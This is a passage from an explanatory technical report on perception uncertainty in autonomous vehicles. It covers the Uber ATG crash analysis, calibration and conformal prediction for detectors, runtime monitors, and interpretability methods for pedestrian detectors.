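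If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to the full permitted force, but only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking then would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later. The slower impact would have been much less dangerous, but most of the useful time had already passed while the software was predicting the wrong path.

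The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which ATG switched off whenever its own system was driving because the Volvo and ATG radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system active. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which favours its product, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle.

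### Software, operator and company

NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. It determines a "probable cause" and lists the factors that contributed to it.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

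NTSB cited as contributing factors ATG's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety. About five months before the crash, ATG had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

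The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not name the software. The NTSB treats classification errors as normal in a system under development, and criticizes ATG for not adequately managing the risk they posed. It found that ATG had increased the danger by designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

Putting the operator first among the causes is a little awkward, since the NTSB also concludes from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. She clearly broke company rules, but ATG's design made one person's attention the main safeguard in the situations its software handled worst.

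### What a false alarm costs

ATG had some reason to worry about false alarms. NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable from a technical point of view. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended ATG's self-driving test cars 25 times, though NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking played a part.

An invented example shows the trade-off between missed hazards and false braking. A network with perfectly calibrated scores flags 540 possible obstacles. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 90 of these are real. Another 40 get 0.5, of which 20 are real. The remaining 400 get 0.05, and 20 of those are real. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each false braking as 1 and each missed hazard as 10 or 100.

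| Lowest score that triggers braking | Hazards missed | False brakings | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 410 | 4,010 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 230 | 2,030 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 410 | 410 | 410 |

If missing a hazard is k times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is about 9% for k = 10 and 1% for k = 100. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If just 2 of the 400 objects with a score of 0.05 were real hazards, the true chance would be 0.5%, and braking for them would do more harm than good even at k = 100.

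Gentle braking makes a false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold. Waiting for more evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but at 43 mph a car travels 19 metres in one second. ATG reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

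Tesla drivers have complained about the opposite error, which they call "phantom braking". On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE22002) into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints that they braked without warning at highway speeds while driver assistance was on (NHTSA, 2022). The investigation eventually covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026) and announced the decision three days later.

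By then NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints. After adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates, it counted about 25,900 incidents. A car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane, until the driver pressed the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions. Reports to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but NHTSA notes that complaints tended to coincide with publicity, so the counts are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked.

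NHTSA did not establish what caused these events, and its closing document does not attribute the braking to uncertain perception. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road, which would be consistent with a network mistaking shadows for obstacles. The agency also found that some patterns in Tesla's data aligned with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

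The absence of collisions suggests that moderate false braking is far less harmful than failing to brake for a pedestrian. It is weaker evidence about the manoeuvres ATG feared. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the level at which ATG's software began to suppress braking, and a driver following closely has much less chance of reacting in time to a full emergency stop.

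## Tests of whether a detector's confidence can be trusted

A car's software can balance a possible hazard against a false alarm only if the detector's confidence scores match how often it is right. To test this, researchers run freely available detectors on public driving datasets and compare the scores with people's labels for the objects. Fairly simple corrections make the scores accurate on familiar kinds of images, but part of the error returns at night, in bad weather or in a new city.

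### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of all n predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

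Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of these are correct. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.60, and 45% of these are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. This average doesn't show that the gap is three times as large for the lower-confidence detections, where a braking threshold is likely to lie. Some researchers therefore also report the largest gap in any bin.

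A detector can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If half of its detections are real and it gives every one a score of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't distinguish real objects from false detections.

For driving, the more serious limitation is that ECE covers only the objects the detector proposed. Suppose the scenes in the example also contained 400 pedestrians for whom the detector never drew a box. It would have found 810 real objects and missed 400, about a third of the total, but its ECE would still be 0.07.

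### Correcting the scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that older, smaller networks were better calibrated than the ones that replaced them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the confidence closer to 1. This can improve accuracy on new images but worsen calibration.

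Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw values by a number T before softmax turns them into scores. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training. The raw values 5, 1 and 1 give a top score of 0.96, but with T = 2 the score falls to 0.79. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But temperature scaling does not help with objects outside the network's classes, because the scores still depend only on the differences between the raw values.

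The correction also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-back ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by fitting the temperature on clean images, then applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, the scaled network had a median ECE of 0.05 across the distortions, against 0.13 without scaling. But on the worst quarter of the distortions, its ECE was 0.18 or more. Each photograph showed a single object, so the experiment could not show how a detector's scores behave when it also has to find objects and draw boxes around them.

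Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on driving data in *Query2Uncertainty*. They used nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar. A detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to that of a real object. They fitted each correction on 40% of the validation data and tested it on the other 60%, first clean and then with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated the camera detector only on Boston scenes and ran it on Singapore scenes. The table gives calibration errors in per cent, averaged over the object classes.

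| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Camera, Boston to Singapore | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression replaces each raw score with the success rate observed for similar scores, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. All the corrections in the table use separate settings for each class, which made a large difference because nuScenes has far more cars than bicycles.

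Under corruption, the lidar detector's corrected error was nearly four times its clean-data value of 1.9%. It was still less than a third of the uncorrected error, so the correction was very useful. But a manufacturer that assumed the clean-data figure would hold in snow would badly underestimate the error.

The correction in the last row also accounts for how familiar an object is. A second model estimates this from how closely the detector's internal representation of the object resembles those of correctly detected training objects. Adding this estimate helped only slightly with the corruptions but cut the error in Singapore by almost a third. The Singapore result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of cities.

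An alternative is to recalibrate the detector for each new condition, but this requires labelled images from that condition. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that recalibrating without such labels is difficult. It adds that miscalibration can vary by class and object size, so one adjustment for a whole city may not be enough.

### Comparing several networks

A single confidence score cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can look for the difference by training an ensemble of networks on the same task, each from different random starting values. The networks should all be unsure when the image itself is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), but they are more likely to disagree when the training data was limited (epistemic uncertainty).

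Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, puts numbers on this. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

H(average of the pₘ) = average of the H(pₘ) + disagreement

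The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one member gives a probability of 0.9 that a shape is a pedestrian and another gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of that average, is 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both members had given 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. The average score is the same in both cases, but more training data is more likely to help in the first case and a clearer view in the second.

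The split can fail when the members confidently make the same mistake. Two networks trained on data without electric scooters may both assign a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong class for a scooter, and then both parts of the entropy are close to zero.

Dropout sampling, which runs one trained network several times with random parts switched off, takes less computation than an ensemble. The software treats each pass as a member of an ensemble, but the outputs may hardly differ. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, found that dropout sampling on one large network performed much like its plain softmax scores. They suspected that the network had learned several redundant routes to the same answer, so switching some off changed little.

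Ensembles have a good record in classifying single images. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, an ensemble of ten networks had an ECE of at most 0.11 on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 distortions, compared with at most 0.18 for temperature scaling. Ensembles also performed best in the benchmarks by Henne and colleagues, which included German traffic signs.

Ensembles and dropout sampling have done less well on whole road scenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried an ensemble of six networks and dropout sampling with six passes. Neither improved calibration on clean data, and the camera ensemble's accuracy score fell from 38 to 33. The difficulty is that each network produces its own boxes, and the software has to match the boxes that belong to the same object. In scenes with rows of traffic cones and barriers, it often merged boxes around neighbouring objects.

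Segmentation avoids this problem because the network labels every pixel, so the software can average predictions pixel by pixel, but the results are still mixed. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared methods on MUAD, a dataset of synthetic driving scenes. An ensemble of four networks raised the segmentation score from 71.6 to 74.9, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.5% to 1.6%. Dropout sampling with ten passes made both measures worse. The calibration errors were all small, so these results don't count against ensembles, but they show that better accuracy doesn't always bring better calibration. *U-SEG* (2026), a large study across several segmentation datasets and network designs, concludes that such methods can give useful estimates in many conditions, but that users have to check that those conditions hold.

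The computation some methods require is a further obstacle. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression add almost no computation at run time, whereas an ensemble of k networks needs k times the computation and storage. Dropout sampling avoids the extra storage but not the extra computation. For example, a camera that records 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If one pass through the detector takes 20 milliseconds, six passes in sequence take 120, and the software would have to skip most of the images. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3.6 metres in that time. Running the passes in parallel restores the speed but requires more hardware and power.

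Some methods need less computation. *Torch-Uncertainty* also tested an ensemble packed into a single network, but it scored only 0.3 points higher on segmentation than the plain network. The familiarity measure of Beemelmanns and colleagues took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as accurate, so it is more plausible for use in a car.

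### Objects outside the training data

An out-of-distribution detector gives a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is. The simplest detectors flag inputs on which the network's own confidence is low. Others measure familiarity inside the network, as above, or learn from artificial examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a detector on street scenes with objects from everyday photographs pasted in at random. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes another approach, in which a second network redraws the scene from the labels that the first one assigned. Where the drawing differs from the photograph, the labels are probably wrong.

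Low confidence alone is a weak sign that an image is unlike the training data. Henne and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset, such as German traffic signs, then tested them with images from another mixed in, such as Belgian signs, and discarded the predictions with the lowest confidence. No method they tested could reject a significant portion of the unfamiliar images without also rejecting many familiar ones that the network had classified correctly.

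Specialised detectors do better on the standard benchmarks. RoadAnomaly has 60 road images with objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, while other test sets focus on small debris. Researchers usually set the threshold so that a detector flags 95% of the pixels in unknown objects, then report the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists results on RoadAnomaly ranging from 2.1% to more than 60%.

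Safety is hard to judge from even the best of these figures. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 2.1% is about 44,000 pixels. Many false alarms from per-pixel methods are along the edges of ordinary objects, according to the review, and software could filter some of them out. The 95% is also a share of pixels, and large objects contribute most of them, so a detector could reach it while missing a small box on the road entirely. Researchers chose the 60 images for their unusual objects, so the benchmark cannot show how many alarms a detector would raise in an hour of ordinary driving.

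### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a rate chosen in advance. If α is the acceptable error rate, then

P(truth lies in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, and for any number of calibration examples.

For example, engineers might want a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true left edge of a pedestrian's box (α = 0.1). They run the detector on 99 labelled examples and rank its errors for that edge by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, they report each new edge as the detector's estimate plus or minus 12 pixels. If a new example comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no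 more than 12 pixels.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new example could have swapped places with any of the calibration examples. If the 99 examples come from clear days and the new one from a foggy night, its error is more likely to be among the largest, and the true rate can fall well below 90%. The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. If nine in ten encounters happen by day with a rate of 95%, and the rest at night with a rate of 45%, the overall rate is still 90%.

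*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whole boxes. Each of a box's four edges has its own range, and the chance that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the four separate chances. With α = 0.1 for each edge, the guarantee for the whole box is therefore only 60%. On three driving datasets, the ranges contained the whole box in 72% to 75% of cases. Making the ranges wider for objects with more estimated aleatoric uncertainty, and narrower for the others, gave tighter boxes with nearly the same coverage.

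The detector was trained on a dataset called BDD, not on CODA, one of the three datasets. However, the researchers used 80% of the CODA data to set the width of the ranges and tested them on the remaining 20%. The calibration and test examples were therefore exchangeable, so the guarantee should have held, and it did. The experiment shows that the method can work with a detector outside its training domain, but it does not show what happens when a car enters a new domain without labelled examples for recalibration. The ranges also surround boxes that the detector has already drawn, so they do not protect against missed objects.

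Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a form of conformal prediction that does count missed objects. It sets the detector's confidence threshold. For a budget of 20% missed objects, engineers choose the highest threshold τ for which

(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.2

where n is the number of calibration images and R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them. They took a widely used detector, YOLOv8x, and left it unchanged. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the misses back within the budget, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

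A car could not brake for 117 false alarms in every image. A tracker would discard many of them because they vanish in the next image, but it can also discard real objects that the detector finds only intermittently. The detector was trained on everyday photographs, and one trained on night driving would probably meet the guarantee with fewer false alarms. Still, the result shows that a guarantee about missed objects can cause many false alarms when the underlying detector is weak. Taylor and colleagues found that earlier work on conformal detection outside medicine did not report how many false alarms the guarantee caused.

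In the same researchers' tests on another dataset, separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand produced far fewer false alarms, at 1.6 to 6.2 per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. But a car can only use a fog threshold if its software recognises fog, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. NHTSA is investigating a similar problem in Tesla's degradation detection.

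Researchers have also tried to maintain the guarantee under shifts they cannot identify. In an experiment outside driving with 26 domains, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method fell short of its guaranteed rate in some mixtures of domains. Calibrating for the worst domain met that rate in every mixture but made the prediction sets far more conservative than necessary. In a car, this approach would give protection at night but cause more false alarms on clear days.

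### Can an uncertainty estimate be trusted?

All of these methods rely on a second prediction to estimate how reliable the first one is. If a network can be wrong about a pedestrian, a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should trust its estimate of its own error.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht take seriously the objection that, although people can label an image "pedestrian", there is no correct label for how uncertain a network should be about it. Drawing many samples does not solve this problem, because the samples come from the networks whose reliability is in doubt.

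Engineers can judge an uncertainty estimate by how well it flags the object detector's failures. They first list the failures that matter, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. They then set a threshold on the uncertainty and measure what share of these failures it catches in a test. ISO 26262 uses the same quantity for hardware checks and calls it diagnostic coverage. The test only checks whether the uncertainty crosses the threshold when the detector fails, so engineers don't need to interpret a value such as 0.3.

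This answer is partly right, since a fallible check can still be useful if its errors are known. But coverage is measured under particular conditions, and the check may fail in the same conditions as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and a monitor catches 90% of the misses by day but 30% at night. Out of 9,000 encounters by day and 1,000 at night, the detector misses 190 pedestrians and the monitor catches 111 of them, or 58%. Engineers who had tested the monitor only by day would expect 19 misses to get past it, but 79 do, 70 of them at night.

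A monitor that examines only the detector's boxes cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed completely, because there is no box to examine. Checking the detector's output against a different sensor can reveal the miss, since that sensor is less likely to fail at the same moment.

### What a monitor has to achieve

A runtime monitor is software that watches the perception network while the car is driving and triggers a response, such as slowing down, when it judges the output to be unreliable. It lowers risk only if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm its false alarms cause. Over a given amount of driving, this requires

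F × c × r × k > A

where F is the number of dangerous perception failures, c is the share that the monitor catches in time, r is the share of those in which the response prevents harm, k is how many times worse a failure is than a false alarm, and A is the number of false alarms.

Suppose there are 10 dangerous failures in 10,000 hours of driving. The monitor catches 80% of them, the response works half the time, and a failure is 100 times as bad as a needless slowdown. The monitor then does more good than harm if it raises fewer than 400 false alarms, or one every 25 hours. At 30 images per second, that is one false alarm per 2.7 million images. False alarms tend to come in runs of consecutive images, and a run counts as one slowdown, which makes the target somewhat easier to meet. Requiring several doubtful images in a row also removes brief errors, but waiting for ten images takes a third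 of a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 10 metres.

Dangerous failures are rare, which makes c hard to measure. If a monitor catches all 30 failures in a test, its true coverage could still be as low as about 90%, at 95% statistical confidence. Showing that it catches at least 99% would require about 300 failures without a miss, and they would have to resemble the failures that occur on the road. Developers can create failures by corrupting images, but the results from Singapore suggest that a new place changes the scores differently than artificial corruption does.

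The value of r depends on what the car can do after an alarm. In the design Henne and colleagues propose, the car switches from its neural networks to a simpler system without machine learning, which brings it to a stop, for example on the hard shoulder. If the fog that triggered the alarm also hides the hard shoulder from that system, r may be close to zero, and a better monitor would hardly help.

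## Checking what a pedestrian detector has learned

A monitor can slow the car when its detector seems unreliable, but it does not explain why the detector fails. The reason is hard to find because perception networks are opaque, which Bosch's engineers list as a separate safety concern. Opacity does not cause a crash by itself, but it allows other weaknesses to go unnoticed until the car is on the road and makes them harder to repair. For example, nobody noticed during development that the stop-sign detector had come to depend on a white line, and the missed sign alone would not have revealed this.

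Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), gives a real example of a visible error that engineers cannot diagnose. After some random black and white pixels were added to a street photograph, a state-of-the-art detector no longer found the pedestrian directly in front of the car. Because people cannot interpret the network's features, engineers cannot identify the cause of the error and remove it.

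### Judging distance by position instead of size

A shortcut is a feature that gives a network the right answers on its training data but fails when conditions change. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) documented a shortcut in MonoDepth, an early network that estimates distances from a single camera image. They tested it on KITTI, a public driving dataset.

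Such a network can use two cues. If it recognises a car and has learned how tall cars are, it can use the car's apparent size:

Z = f × H / h

Here Z is the distance, f the camera's focal length, H the car's real height and h its height in the image. Alternatively, it can use the point where the car touches the road:

Z = f × Y / y

Here Y is the height of the camera above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the car's wheels appear in the image.

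To separate the cues, the researchers cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into other images as if they were up to three times as far away. The estimated distances were close to the true ones when both size and position changed, as in a real photograph. They were slightly too long and more scattered when only the position changed, and they stayed the same when only the size changed.

An obstacle's position in the image gives the right distance only if the ground is flat and the camera angle is known. KITTI's camera is fixed rigidly to the car, so the shortcut works well there and ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal it. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a camera tilt of two to three degrees by cropping the images at different heights. The network's depth maps reflected only about 70% of the shift, and its distance estimates for obstacles changed with the tilt. In unmodified images,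 where the car's suspension moves the horizon slightly, the depth maps reflected 60% of the shift.

Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a pedestrian is 30 metres away. If braking tips the camera down by one degree, the pedestrian's feet move up in the image. A network that corrects for 60% of the tilt would overestimate the distance as about 35 metres when the car needs to stop.

The researchers also pasted in a fridge and a dog, which were not in the training data. MonoDepth did not reliably detect them, and its depth map showed flat road in their place. It needed a strong edge where an object meets the ground. The pasting alone does not explain the result, because pasted cars caused no such trouble. MonoDepth is old and newer networks may use other cues, but it is not the only network that relies on context. Dreyer (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation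 and Object Detection*, traced the outputs of more recent networks to background features.

### What testing alone costs

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that ISO 26262 considers manual inspection of algorithms an important safety measure. A trained network contains little that can be inspected this way, so statistical testing is the main evidence of its safety.

Testing for rare failures takes a very long time. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to make this chance at most 5%:

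(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

US roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate through test driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, more than 27 years. A single death, even one due to bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, each substantial change to the software also restarts the count.

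Engineers can shorten testing by counting missed pedestrians instead of deaths. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 takes 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. But the validation part of Cityscapes, a standard set of street images, contains only 2,939 pedestrians, and by Feifel's count 416 of them are both close to the car and clearly visible. Detecting all 416 would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.7%, assuming that people in the same image count as independent trials. On the road, a detector gets another chance with each new image, but a shortcut can make it miss the same person every time.

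The result also depends on which pedestrians are counted. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual metrics are unsuited to evaluating detectors for driving. The standard score averages the share of missed pedestrians over several permitted levels of false detections. In Feifel's thesis, three versions of one detector had standard scores of 9.6%, 10.6% and 10.9%. When he counted only close, clearly visible pedestrians and ignored false detections caused by badly placed boxes, the order reversed, with scores of 2.6%, 2.3% and 1.6%. A fourth version was best on both measures. The reversal could be due to chance, because with 416 pedestrians a gap of one percentage point is about four people. In that case, the test is too small to choose between the versions.

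*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) examines an argument that a detector's boxes, suitably enlarged, will always cover the pedestrian. Engineers can be certain that this holds for their data and still be wrong about the road. To apply the result to the road, they have to assume that the network will behave in its operational design domain as it did on the data. That assumption can be false if the network has learned a shortcut.

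### Heatmaps

The most familiar way to look for shortcuts is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for an output. The simplest kind measures how much the detector's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for a pedestrian highlights the pavement beside the person, engineers have reason to suspect a shortcut.

Some heatmaps reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Randomising the later layers barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular technique. These maps follow the edges in the image, which is why they look convincing to people. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, also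 widely used, passed the test.

Even a heatmap that passes covers only one image, and Schwalbe points out that it gives no insight into how the network encodes what it sees. If the lower half of a pedestrian lights up, the detector may have found legs, or it may have found a strong edge between shoes and road, as in MonoDepth. The difference affects when the detector will fail. If it relies on legs, for example, it might miss a person in a long coat.

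### Finding "head" and "leg" inside a network

Concept analysis tests directly whether a network represents something people have a word for. A typical version works as follows.

1. People mark the concept, such as "leg", in a set of images.
2. Engineers choose a layer of the trained network, run the images through it and record the layer's outputs, called activations. In many image networks these form a coarse grid over the image, with a list of numbers a at each position.
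3. They train a small classifier that calculates σ(w·a + b) at every position, where σ converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network unchanged. The list of weights w is a direction among the activations, and moving along it makes "leg" more likely.
4. They enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image, count every score above 0.5 as "leg", and divide the area where the classifier and the people agree by the area that either marked. If the classifier marks 60 pixels, people mark 50 and 40 of these overlap, the result is 40/70, or 0.57.

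The classifier has to be simple, because a large one might learn to find legs on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the detector. Even with a simple classifier, high accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about legs, which the detector may not use. To check whether the detector uses it, engineers calculate the gradient g of the pedestrian score with respect to the layer's activations. If w·g is positive, where w is the classifier's weight vector for "leg", moving the activations slightly in the direction of w raises the pedestrian score.

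Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, used the method to check whether networks represent distant pedestrians, who look small, separately from close ones. A network that did so might have a safety weakness at one distance. She tested two image classifiers and the object detector Mask R-CNN on five concepts: leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. An earlier version of the method had scored below 0.05 on body parts, no better than marking the whole image, so she first changed the training settings. She then estimated each person's size from the distances between marked joints and sorted people into "far", "middle" and "close".

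A classifier trained on all sizes did about equally well on each size group, after adjusting for the fact that errors on small objects lower the score more. Training on a single group sometimes made the results worse, even for that group. In the best layers, the directions for single groups were similar to the direction for all sizes together, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The networks therefore seem to use mostly the same representation of a leg at all the sizes tested.

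But the "far" pedestrians in this study were still fairly close, with estimated heights of 20% to 38% of the image, and Schwalbe left out anyone smaller. With a camera that has a 40-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall falls below 20% at about 12 metres, and a car at city speed may need more than that distance to stop. The far group's direction also differed most from the overall direction. The result is reassuring about nearby pedestrians, but a safety engineer would need the same test on people who appear smaller and on a network trained for driving.

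A direction is useful as evidence only if a second analysis finds the same one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, repeated the search 15 times per concept in each of six networks, from different starting conditions. For the three object detectors, the concepts were "head", "torso" and "legs". They defined stability as

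stability = average F1 score × average cosine similarity between runs

The F1 score, between 0 and 1, measures how well the classifier distinguishes one concept from the others. When the classifier used all of a layer's activations, the best layer of each detector reached a stability of only 0.63 to 0.71. In an early layer of the detector YOLOv5, the average similarity between runs was 0.35, which means the directions were about 70 degrees apart. Averaging the activations over all positions in the image raised the best values to between 0.88 and 0.92, but it discards location, so the classifier can detect legs in the image but not locate them. The researchers recommend at least 40 to 60 example images per concept.

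The sign of w·g indicates whether a concept counted for or against a detection. They also checked this sign by comparing the ordinary gradient with the gradient averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. The signs agreed in at least 90% of cases in every layer. That is good enough for a statement about thousands of detections, but an engineer investigating one missed pedestrian could be looking at a case where the signs disagree.

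Street scenes are harder than these tests, which used body parts cut from images of people who filled at least 20,000 pixels and placed on a background of random noise. Stability also doesn't establish correctness, because 15 runs could produce the same direction even if it actually represents bare skin.

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes further gaps. Nearly all methods that locate concepts assume that each activation belongs to a place in the image, which is not reliably true of vision transformers, a newer type of network. Little work covers concepts that involve movement, though movement distinguishes a pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a truck. People also have to think of a concept before they can look for it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this last restriction by extracting features from a network without labels.

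### Detectors built to be interpretable

Engineers can also build a network whose last steps people can follow, instead of searching a finished one. In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) modified an existing pedestrian detector called CSP. Their version learns a few prototypes, each a list of 256 numbers that stands for a typical pedestrian. At every position in the image, it measures the distance between the network's activations and each prototype, and reports a pedestrian if the activations are close enough to a prototype. Training moves the activations for pedestrians towards the prototypes and those for the background away from them.

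The table gives the standard miss rates on Cityscapes images, in per cent. The simplified CSP is the fairer comparison for the prototype detector because both lack the same two refinements of the full CSP.

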